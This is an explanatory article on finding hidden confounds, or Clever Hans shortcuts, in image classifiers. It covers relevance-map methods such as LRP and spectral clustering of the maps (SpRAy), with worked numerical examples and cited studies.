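# Automated discovery of hidden confounds in image datasets

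## What a hidden confound is and why test accuracy misses it

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse", "boat" or "pneumonia". It learns from a dataset of labeled pictures and comes to use almost any feature that helps predict the labels. Some of these features are part of what the label means, such as a horse's legs and mane or a boat's hull. Others only happen to occur with the label in that dataset, such as a photographer's watermark, a black border or the mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of an X-ray. A classifier that relies on these incidental features can score well on pictures from the same dataset but fail on pictures from elsewhere. Automated discovery of hidden confounds is the search for such features when nobody knows beforehand what they are.

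A confound is an image feature that correlates with a class label in the dataset but is not part of what the label means. Some confounds are artefacts, such as watermarks, borders and rulers, which come from the way people collected or processed the images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses pictures of birds to distinguish two origins of confounds. Water behind waterbirds is "world-induced", because these birds do spend more of their time on water. A signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures is "sampling-induced", because it comes from how the dataset was put together. A new photographer's pictures may lack the signature, but most pictures of waterbirds will still show water, so a model that relies on the water may go much longer before it fails noticeably.

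A model shows Clever Hans behaviour when its correct predictions rely on a confound. The name comes from a Berlin horse who became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) recounts how he was found in 1907 to be reading his questioner's body language. The trick had lasted because his answers were right. Other writers call much the same problem shortcuts, spurious correlations or confounders. A confound differs from a backdoor, which is a trigger that an attacker plants in the training data. Confounds get into the data unintentionally and appear alongside genuine signs of the class, which Anders and colleagues think makes them harder to detect.

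### Present, learned and influential

Three claims about a confound are easy to confuse. The first is that it is present in the data, meaning that the feature appears more often with one label than with the others. Anyone who knows what to count can check this without a model. The second is that the model has learned it, meaning that the activations (the values that units inside the network take for a given image) differ depending on whether the feature is there. The third is that it is influential, meaning that adding or removing the feature would change the model's predictions. A confound can be present in the data and learned by the model without being influential.

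Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained chest X-ray classifiers and then tested how well another model could predict the patient's age from a late internal layer. For the classifier of effusion (fluid around the lungs), the average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age. The effusion classifier had therefore learned some information about age, though it wasn't trained to predict it.

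A model can encode age without using it to make a diagnosis, and a skin-disease model appeared to do this for acne. Acne patients in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model encoded age strongly and performed unequally across ages. But when the team trained versions that encoded age more or less strongly, the inequality did not change systematically. The rank correlation for acne was −0.177 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.224 (p = 0.016) that counted as shortcut learning for effusion, so the acne case illustrates the difference between encoding age and using it but does not prove that the model ignored age.

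Work on text shows more clearly that models trained on the same data can depend on different patterns. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) examined two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same set of sentence pairs. In that dataset, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86). The researchers edited surface patterns out of the sentences, observed how the predictions changed, and confirmed that BERT depended on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Patterns associated with "contradiction" affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. In a sentiment task, they found no patterns in use. Counting how often patterns and labels occur together in the dataset would not have revealed these differences.

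This is why the search starts from a trained model rather than from the images alone. If the search finds no confound, that result applies only to the model examined. Another network trained on the same images may well use a feature that this one ignored.

### Why a held-out test set hides the problem

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a part of the dataset that they held back from training. This catches a model that has memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on a confound, because a random split leaves the watermark roughly equally common in both parts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, extend the point to validation data, which developers use to choose between candidate models. A model that relies on the confound scores well there too, so developers may pick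 it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) observes that the weakness appears on inputs from outside the original distribution.

Suppose 20% of the pictures in one class contain a small tag, and the classifier has learned to rely on it.

| Pictures of the class | Share | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy once the tag is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 20% | 98% | 70% |
| Untagged | 80% | 90% | 90% |
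| All | 100% | 91.6% | 86% |

A developer would normally see only the 91.6% figure, and a sound classifier that recognises 91.6% of both tagged and untagged pictures would produce the same figure. The test set contains no tag-free copies of the tagged pictures, so the developer does not see the results in the right-hand column. Even someone who measured them might dismiss a 5.6-point fall in the average, although it comes from a 28-point fall for a fifth of the class.

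A tag can also make a model mislabel pictures of other classes, which the table does not show. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The experimenters added a patch to some of the dog pictures used for training. As the share of dog pictures with the patch rose, accuracy fell on dogs without the patch and on ships with it.

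Average accuracy can hide poor results on one group in real data as well. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a public GitHub collection started for the disease. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of an existing medical image model, and it reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set, with both classes weighted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it classified 40% of the patients there without COVID-19 as positive. The team traced these errors to text-like annotations on the scans, which the underlying model used as a basis for rating images as similar. In another test, they added a logo to every picture in a truck-recognition task, and the accuracy of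 a classifier built on the general-purpose model CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

In the X-ray case, splitting the score by source was enough to expose the weakness, but only because the team knew where each image came from. A developer without that information has to find the groups first.

### Maps, activations and clusters

A relevance map gives each pixel of an image a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Overlaid on the image in colour, it shows roughly where the evidence for the prediction lay. These maps can differ greatly between images of the same class. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows a network that relies on the wheelhouse to recognise some ships and on the sails or bow to recognise others. Activations are the values the network computes internally for an image. They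 don't have to correspond to a location in the image, which makes them useful for features such as an overall colour cast. On their own, though, they show what the model has registered but not whether the prediction depends on it.

Clustering sorts similar items into groups without anyone naming the groups first. In a simple example, Delzer and Bender coloured half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits red and left all the other digits white. The relevance data for the zeros fell into two distinct clusters, one for zeros the model recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

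A single map could not have revealed that division. Many pictures do not contain the confound, and their maps will look reasonable. The watermark on horse photographs that made this line of research well known appears on about a fifth of them. At that rate, ten pictures drawn at random from the class will all lack the watermark about one time in nine. If only one picture in a hundred carries a confound, a reader who checks a hundred maps still has a better than one-in-three chance of never seeing it. Even if one map shows a bright spot in the corner, the reader cannot tell from that map whether the same spot recurs elsewhere.

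Reading more maps helps up to a point, but it is slow, and Anders and colleagues stress that its success depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the field. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that they inspected maps for all 20 classes of a benchmark by hand without noticing that their network used the padding at the edge of aeroplane pictures. Only the clustering revealed it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a model's flaw to someone who doesn't already know about it. They built deliberately flawed models, for instance by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children in the pre-puberty class. When only untagged images were available, the explanation methods could not reliably distinguish flawed models from sound ones. Some maps also highlighted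 the tag in models that did not depend on it. In a further study, 200 participants judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. None of the explanations helped participants who had received no warning. Among those who had been warned, only a test for a named concept helped, and only when the signal was visible.

None of the methods in that study groups the maps of a whole dataset, so its results are strong evidence against single maps but less direct evidence against the clustered search. The false alarms are also a problem for the clustered search, because a cluster of misleading maps is itself misleading.

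### Why tests for named concepts come too late

The concept test in that study works on the model's activations. An investigator collects one set of images with a feature, such as stripes, and another set without it. A simple classifier then finds the direction in which the activations of the two sets differ, and the investigator measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small step in that direction. Unlike a relevance map, the result applies to the whole model and refers to a named feature.

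But a concept test requires someone to name the suspected confound first. To test for hospital tags, for example, someone has to suspect them already and gather images with and without them. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using the test only for a concept known ahead of time. Testing a long list of likely confounds may be worth doing for common artefacts, but the list will include only what its compiler thought of. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points to imaging cues that networks can exploit but people do not readily see, and such a list would miss some of these. Concept tests become useful again once a search has found a candidate to name.

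### Spurious for what purpose?

Even when a feature is plainly visible, it can be hard to judge whether it is a confound. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier, built on statistical summaries of small image patches, on everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. The network was ahead by about 25 percentage points for sheep, but the two were fairly close for boats, at 77.20% and 70.88% average precision, a score for how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that do not. Despite the similar scores for boats, relevance maps suggested that the two classifiers relied on different parts of the image. Most of the relevance fell on the boat itself in the network and on the water below it in the older classifier.

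Whether the water is a confound depends on the task. Water is decent evidence of a boat when someone is sorting a harbour's photo archive, so relying on it may do no harm. The same reliance is a serious defect if they need to find boats on trailers or in dry dock. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point by reversing their bird example. If the task were to classify the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious.

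Researchers use different criteria for calling a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. More often, researchers objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104). Others objected that it could do harm (80) or that a person would not use it (53), and some papers gave several reasons. One of Bell and Wang's examples is a photograph of an angler holding a tench, a freshwater fish. The dataset allows one label per picture and has no class for "angler" or "person", so everything but the fish counts as irrelevant, even though the photograph could be interpreted in other ways.

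A watermark is a confound for nearly any use of a classifier. Whether context, such as water, snow or a person holding a fish, is also a confound depends on what the classifier is for, and no clustering algorithm can decide that.

### The order of work

The search therefore uses both algorithms and people. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced the basic approach with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters relevance maps, and later methods vary its steps. The first step is to compute a relevance map or a set of activations for every image of a class. An algorithm then groups the images by similarity. Because a dataset may have a thousand classes, the method ranks the classes or groups by how clearly they stand apart. A person starts at the top of the list, looks for what the images in a group have in common and judges whether it is part of what the label means. The group is only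 a candidate cluster until someone confirms that its images share a confound. The last step is to test the suspected feature by removing it from images that have it, or adding it to images that lack it, and checking whether the predictions change.

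## Computing relevance maps that can be compared

A clustering algorithm compares relevance maps number by number. For its groups to reflect what the model relied on, every map must come from the same method with the same settings, and the preprocessing must keep the differences that matter.

Clustering the photographs themselves would be simpler, but when Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on the horse pictures, the groups followed the layout and colours of the scene rather than the watermark. The watermark covers only a few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are. But in the relevance map of a model that relies on the watermark, those pixels hold much of the total relevance.

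### How LRP distributes the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output score for one class and passes it backwards through the network until it reaches the pixels. If $f(x)$ is the score for image $x$ and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$, the conservation rule is

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The same holds at every layer on the way, much as the current entering a junction in a circuit equals the current leaving it, a comparison that Anders and colleagues make. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among the units $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. The contribution $z_{ij}$ is usually the value of the input multiplied by the weight of the connection. Each input then adds up its shares from all the units it feeds:

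$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

For example, a layer might have three inputs, with values 1, 2 and 1, and two units, A and B, with no bias terms. The weights into A are 3, 1 and −1, and the weights into B are 0, 0.5 and 1. A's activation is therefore 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and B's is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If the output score is 2A + B, it equals 10, and A contributes 8 and B contributes 2.

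| Input | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The first input contributed three quarters of A's activation, so it gets three quarters of A's relevance. The third input lowered A and raised B. Its relevance is slightly negative, so on balance it counted against the class. The total relevance is still 10.

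### What the other rules change

The basic formula becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 8 received contributions of 50 and −49, their sum would be 1 and the two inputs would get relevances of 400 and −392. Numbers of that size would dominate any comparison between maps. Several variants of the rule deal with this problem. The table applies them to unit A alone, which has a relevance of 8 and inputs that contribute 3, 2 and −1.

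| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | −1.6 | 6.4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 5.3 | 3.6 | −0.9 | 8 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 8 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | −8 | 8 |

The epsilon rule adds a small number, ε, to the absolute value of the denominator so that it can't approach zero. This causes some relevance to be lost. Setting ε to 1 makes the loss visible here, but in practice ε is much smaller.

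The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 0 it is the same as the basic rule, and as γ grows the negative shares shrink. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and multiplies the two sets of shares by α and β. The total relevance stays the same if α + β = 1. Setting β to 0 removes negative relevance, while α = 2 and β = −1 make it prominent.

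Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 throughout their image network. Later practice uses different rules at different depths. Anders and colleagues applied the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle, and a rule designed for values with fixed limits, such as pixel values, near the input.

The first layer needs its own rule because a contribution is a value times a weight, so a pixel whose value is zero gets no relevance even if the model depends on it heavily. In some pipelines zero means black, and a black border is the kind of artefact the search should find. Lapuschkin's team had this problem in video games with black backgrounds and solved it with a rule for the lowest layer that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights, without using the pixel values.

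The older patch-based classifier, which relied on the watermark, needed another rule. The researchers spread each feature's relevance evenly over the patch it summarises, which made the maps coarser than the network's. Two models' maps can therefore look different partly because they were computed with different rules, so the rules should stay fixed within one search.

### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

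A plain gradient map shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, not how much each pixel contributed to the score. In a linear model, for example, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the gradient at each pixel is just its weight. Every picture therefore has the same map, with or without the watermark, and clustering the maps cannot separate the pictures. Here LRP multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, so the maps of pictures with and without the watermark differ. A deep network's gradients vary from image to image, but they still measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

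Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two methods on networks trained to play Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. LRP placed relevance on the ball and, later in training, on the tunnel that the networks learned to open through the bricks. The gradient maps were blurrier and highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself. They did not respond to the tunnel, so they did not show the change of strategy. Several of these researchers had developed LRP, and they compared only the maps, not clusters made from them. The comparison therefore gives a reason to expect poorer clusters from plain gradients, but it does not measure how much poorer they would be.

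Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often plain black, and changes it into the real image in small steps. It averages the gradient over those steps and multiplies the average at each pixel by the difference between the two images at that pixel. The averaging smooths out some of the noise in a single gradient, but each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so 50 steps on a class of 1,000 images take 50,000 of these passes instead of 1,000. A pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, a black border scores zero even if the network relies on it.

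Grad-CAM weights each channel of a late convolutional layer's activations by its average gradient, adds the channels and discards the negative values. The resulting map is smooth but only as fine as that layer's grid, which in many networks is 7×7 for an image 224 pixels wide.

| Method | Resolution | Sign | What the scores add up to | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixel | Lost when only the size is kept | Nothing fixed | One forward, one backward |
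| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | Kept | Score minus the baseline's score | One forward and one backward per step |
| Grad-CAM | Grid of one layer | Positive only | Nothing fixed | One forward, one backward |
| LRP | Pixel with most rules | Kept with most rules | The score, less any loss to epsilon | One forward, one backward |

Delzer and Bender note that any of these methods can in principle supply the maps. They used concept relevance propagation, a version of LRP that can restrict the backward pass to selected channels. They based this choice on consistency with an existing implementation, not on a comparison of the clusters that different methods produce.

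LRP is a sensible default because it takes little compute and gives each pixel a signed score. Its main practical drawback is that every type of layer needs a suitable rule, and Lapuschkin's team had to treat the normalisation layers of their network separately. If a layer has no rule, Integrated Gradients is easier to apply because it needs only gradients.

### Which images and which output

Researchers usually analyse one class at a time. If they analysed horses and boats together, the largest differences would be between the two classes, and the watermark would be a minor one. But when classes are analysed separately, a confound shared by several of them turns up in several analyses, and a person has to notice the match. In ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Anders and colleagues found a watermark on pictures of cartons that also appears on pictures of other things.

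The images can come from the training set or from data held back from training. Lapuschkin's team used the test set, which worked for the horse images because the watermark was about as common there as in the training set. Training sets are usually larger, which helps if the confound is rare, but a network may have memorised some of the training images.

In one experiment by Delzer and Bender, a classifier had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background indicated the correct answer in 98% of the training images. The classifier labelled every training image correctly, including the 2% with misleading backgrounds, but its accuracy on the worst group of test images was 1.8%. It must have classified the misleading training images largely by memorising details, so the relevance maps for those images may show the memorised details rather than anything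 the model uses to classify new images.

Held-out data, by contrast, may contain too few images from rare groups to form a convincing cluster. The validation set in that experiment had only two images from each rare group. Delzer and Bender computed maps for both the training and validation images. When both are used, recording which set each image came from makes it easy to spot a cluster made up only of training images.

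The next choice is which output to explain, since a classifier has one score per class and LRP can start from any of them. For comparable maps, it should start from the class under study for every image, even where the model predicted another class. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a shipwreck on land that the patch-based classifier labelled "aeroplane". The map for "boat" showed strong evidence against a boat, as expected from a classifier that relies on water. A map for "aeroplane" would have explained a different decision, so comparing it with the maps of other boats would not have made sense. It is also better to start from the raw score than from the final probability, which depends on the scores of all the other classes as well.

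### Sign, scale and colour

Setting negative relevance to zero makes a map look less cluttered, but it can hide confounds. A confound that belongs to one class often appears as negative evidence in another. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to separate smiling from non-smiling faces after adding a watermark that was usually bold on the smiling faces and faint on the others. For a non-smiling face with a bold watermark, the map for "Not Smiling" showed positive relevance on the mouth and negative relevance on the watermark.

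Suppose the mouth scores 5 and the watermark −3. Setting negative values to zero makes this map identical to that of a model that uses only the mouth. Taking absolute values keeps the watermark visible but makes −3 indistinguishable from +3, so faces on which the watermark hurt the prediction are grouped with faces on which it helped. Keeping the sign avoids both problems.

LRP's scores add up to the model's output, so a confident prediction produces a stronger map than a less confident one, even if the pattern is the same. For example, maps with the values (6, 4) and (3, 2) have the same proportions but are 3.6 apart in Euclidean distance. If the difference in scale isn't corrected, the clustering may group images by confidence.

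Dividing each map by its largest absolute value makes these two identical, and Lapuschkin's team scaled their Atari maps this way for display. However, a single extreme pixel can then shrink all the other values to nearly zero. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values is less sensitive to extreme pixels. Dividing by the plain sum is unsafe because positive and negative relevance may cancel, leaving a divisor close to zero.

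Colour images give three relevance scores per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues added them together, which is convenient for display and harmless when the confound has a location, like a watermark in a corner. If the confound is a colour, the sum can erase it. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 have the same sum as scores of 1, 1 and 1, although only the first set depends on red alone. Anders and colleagues therefore kept the channels separate when they planted a colour confound in a fifth of one class of handwritten digits. Separate channels triple the amount of data, but it is worth running the analysis both ways because nobody knows beforehand whether the confound is a colour.

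### Pooling to a coarse grid

The clustering needs maps of the same shape and works better if they are small. Sum-pooling achieves both by laying a grid over each map and adding up the relevance in each cell, which leaves the total relevance unchanged. Lapuschkin's image network took inputs of 227×227 pixels, so a 20×20 grid reduced each map from 51,529 numbers to 400. The researchers report that this sped up the analysis and made its results more robust.

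They also tried grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 50×50 and found qualitatively similar results. Cells in the 5×5 grid are about 45 pixels wide, which suggests that fine resolution matters less than one might expect and that Grad-CAM's coarseness is not in itself a strong objection to it. But the confounds in those pictures were a tag near the bottom corner, padding along the edges and water below boats, all of which a coarse grid separates from the object. A small mark next to the object could share a cell with it, and summing the relevance in that cell could hide the mark's contribution. Positive and negative relevance within a cell can also cancel.

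No single setting suits every confound. Delzer and Bender tried raw scores, averages over channels and downsampled maps, and for some datasets they got usable clusters only after extensive tuning. They knew which confound they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results. A practical response is to choose a few settings in advance, run them all and inspect the clusters each one produces.

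### When the mark moves

The distance between two maps depends on which cells hold the relevance. In the following example, a classifier relies mostly on a watermark. The map for each tagged picture has 10 units of relevance, 8 on the watermark and 2 on the horse. Cells not shown are zero.

| Picture | Bottom left | Top left | Centre | Top right | Distance from the first map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
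| Mark bottom left, horse in the centre | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark bottom left, horse top right | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Mark top left, horse in the centre | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 11.3 |
| No mark, horse in the centre | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 11.3 |

The first two maps are close together, even though the horse has moved, because the mark is in the same corner. The third picture has the same mark in a different corner, and its map is as far from the first as the map of a picture with no mark. Once the mark leaves its cell, the distance between the maps is the same whether the mark moves to the next cell or to the opposite side of the image.

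The horse watermark shows a mild form of this problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it in two clusters instead of one, the first of portrait pictures and the second of landscape pictures, probably because fitting both formats to the same square grid changes the watermark's position and proportions. Anyone looking at the two clusters can see that they share a watermark. If it appeared in ten positions instead of two, each cluster would hold only a tenth of the watermarked pictures, and some might be too small to stand out.

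Coarser pooling helps when the mark moves only a little. If one large cell covered the whole left side of the example, the first and third maps would become identical and both would remain 11.3 away from the map without a mark. Pooling that is too coarse removes the difference it should preserve. With a single cell for the whole image, all four maps would have the value 10.

The other remedy is to align the images. An analyst can shift and scale X-rays so that the anatomy lines up, which helps with marks in a fixed position relative to the body, but not with marks that technicians place anywhere. For photographs, the analyst can crop a window around the strongest relevance in each map and cluster the windows. This groups marks that appear in different places, but a patch of high relevance on a horse's head may then look much like one on a watermark, so the comparison has to include the pixels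 under the patch as well as their relevance.

Computing relevance at a hidden layer can avoid the problem, because deeper layers tend to represent a feature similarly wherever it appears in the image.

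## Clustering the maps step by step

After pooling, each relevance map is a short list of numbers, 400 of them for a 20×20 grid. SpRAy groups these lists by spectral clustering, which links similar maps into a network and then looks for parts of the network with few links between them. Delzer and Bender note that SpRAy's inventors gave no explicit reason for choosing this method, and suggest it may be because spectral clustering can handle irregularly shaped groups. The simpler k-means algorithm assigns each item to the nearest of several centres, so it tends to split long or curved groups. Relevance maps can form such a group if, for example, the horses in a class stand at every position from the left of the picture to the right. Maps for neighbouring positions then resemble each other, but maps from the two ends have little in common.

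The algorithm has six steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of maps.
2. Link each map to its k nearest neighbours and record the links in an affinity matrix, W.
3. Compute the Laplacian, L = D − W, where D holds the number of links each map has.
4. Find the smallest eigenvalues of L and their eigenvectors.
5. Use the eigenvectors as new coordinates for the maps. These coordinates are the spectral embedding.
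6. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the new coordinates to give each map a cluster label.

### From maps to a network

Six maps are enough to follow the calculation by hand. Suppose all the relevance falls either on a watermark or on the horse, so one number describes each map.

| Map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance on the watermark | 90% | 80% | 70% | 35% | 25% | 20% |

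With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of map 1 are maps 2 and 3, and those of map 4 are maps 5 and 6. Finding the neighbours of the other maps gives two separate triangles, maps 1 to 3 and maps 4 to 6.

The entry $w_{ij}$ of the affinity matrix is 1 if map $j$ is among the k nearest neighbours of map $i$, and 0 otherwise. The matrix may be asymmetric, because a map at the edge of a group can have a neighbour that is closer to other maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues made it symmetric by setting both $w_{ij}$ and $w_{ji}$ to 1 if either was 1. They also tried replacing the ones with the distances between the maps, and got very similar results. Delzer and Bender describe another option, the Gaussian weight $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as the distance $d$ between them grows.

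The degree of a map is the sum of its row in W, which here is the number of its links. The degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian therefore has each map's degree on the diagonal and −1 wherever two maps share a link.

### Why zero eigenvalues count the groups

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers $f$, one per map, that L merely rescales, so that $Lf = \lambda f$. The factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors of the Laplacian carry information about groups because of this identity:

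$$f^\top L f = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$$

The right-hand side adds up the squared differences across all the links. If $f$ has length 1, the left-hand side equals $\lambda$. A small eigenvalue therefore means that linked maps have similar values in $f$.

Von Luxburg (2007) uses this identity in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* to prove that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups. If $\lambda$ is zero, the sum is zero. No term can be negative, so every term must be zero, and any two linked maps must have the same value. All maps connected by a chain of links therefore share one value, which can differ only between groups with no link between them.

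The two triangles therefore allow two independent solutions, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which give two zero eigenvalues. Every other solution is a mixture of these two. Three separate groups would give three zero eigenvalues, and so on. A triangle on its own has the eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3, and the eigenvalues of separate networks combine, so the six maps have 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3.

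### When the groups touch

Real maps rarely fall into completely separate groups. Suppose the watermark's share in map 3 is 60% instead of 70%. The two nearest neighbours of map 3 are now map 2, at a distance of 20 points, and map 4, at 25. Map 1 is 30 points away, but its link to map 3 survives because map 3 is still among the two nearest to map 1. The only change is a new link between maps 3 and 4:

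$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 3 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero, because the network is now in one piece, but the second is still much closer to zero than to the third. The jump from the second to the third is the eigengap. By the rule in *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding* (2013), the number of groups is the $i$ for which $\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i$ is largest. The jump is 2.56 after the second eigenvalue, compared with 0.44 after the first and 1.56 after the fifth, so the rule still gives two groups.

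The first eigenvector has the same value for every map, so it cannot separate them. The second is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1). Its signs put maps 1 to 3 in one group and maps 4 to 6 in the other. The values for maps 3 and 4 are closer to zero because these two maps lie on the border between the groups.

Hopping between maps along randomly chosen links also shows that the groups are distinct. The links of maps 1 to 3 have seven ends within that group, and only one belongs to the link that leads out, so in the long run one hop in seven from a triangle would leave it. Von Luxburg shows that spectral clustering with a normalised Laplacian approximately minimises the chance of leaving a group.

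The approximation has no general guarantee of quality. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped networks with some rungs missing. Cutting just two links would divide these networks evenly, but the unnormalised method separates the two long sides and cuts every remaining rung. The clusters are therefore a reasonable division of the maps but not always the best one.

### From eigenvectors to cluster labels

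Signs are enough to divide maps into two groups, but not more. Von Luxburg shows this with 200 numbers drawn from four bell curves, all weakly linked to each other. The second eigenvector separates groups 1 and 2 from groups 3 and 4. The third separates 1 and 4 from 2 and 3, and the fourth separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Together, the three eigenvectors distinguish all four groups.

The algorithm therefore places the chosen eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a table. Each row gives the new coordinates of one map, perhaps two to ten numbers instead of the original 400. If the groups are completely separate, all the maps in a group have identical coordinates, and any clustering algorithm can sort them. If a few links connect the groups, the maps in each group lie close together instead.

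When several eigenvalues are zero, the software may return any mixture of the corresponding eigenvectors, so the signs in a single column may be meaningless. But the values are still constant within each group, so clustering the rows recovers the correct groups.

### Choosing the number of neighbours

Von Luxburg warns that the results can be quite sensitive to how the network is built, and in 2007 she knew of no systematic study of the effect. The six maps, with map 3 at 60%, show how much the number of neighbours can matter.

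| Neighbours per map | Eigenvalues | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 | After the fourth |
| 2 | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | After the second |
| 3 | 0, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 | Three equal gaps |
| 5 | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | After the first |

With one neighbour each, the triangles become two chains of three maps, and the gap rule suggests four groups even though only two eigenvalues are zero. With three neighbours, links between the groups make them less distinct. With five, every map is linked to every other, so the network contains no information about groups.

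Lapuschkin's team set k to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 7 for a class of 1,000 if the logarithm is natural. This follows a rule of thumb from von Luxburg's tutorial, based on results about how many neighbours keep a very large network connected. The rule can prevent maps that share a rare confound from forming a separate group. If only five images in the class have a watermark, each of their maps can link to at most four others with the watermark, so at least three of its seven links must lead to maps without it, however similar the five are. The five maps could form a separate group if k were 4, the value Anders and colleagues used for coloured digits.

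If k is too low, the network tends to break into many small pieces, often of near-duplicates. Von Luxburg recommends a k that leaves the network connected or in only a few pieces. In a search for confounds, though, a small detached group may be what the analyst is looking for, so the pieces are worth inspecting before raising k. If k is too high, many classes appear to consist of a single group.

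A Gaussian weight adds a second setting, σ. A very large σ gives near and distant neighbours almost the same weight, while a very small one makes nearly all the weights close to zero. A common starting point for σ is the average distance to the k-th neighbour.

Linking all maps within a fixed distance avoids choosing k, but it works badly when groups differ in density. A distance short enough to keep near-duplicates apart from other images may leave most of the remaining maps with no links. Von Luxburg therefore recommends nearest neighbours as the first choice.

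### Normalising the Laplacian

The eigenvalues of L depend on the size of the groups. If every map in a group has a link to every other, the group's nonzero eigenvalues equal the number of maps, so they are 3 for a triangle and 100 for a group of 100. Dividing by the degrees removes most of this effect. There are two common versions:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2} \qquad L_{\text{rw}} = D^{-1} L$$

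The two have the same eigenvalues, and the number of zeros again equals the number of separate groups. *Advanced Graph Clustering Methods* (2024) notes that no eigenvalue can exceed 2. The nonzero values are now 1.5 for a separate triangle and about 1.01 for a fully linked group of 100. For the six maps with the extra link, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63, and the largest gap is still between the second and third.

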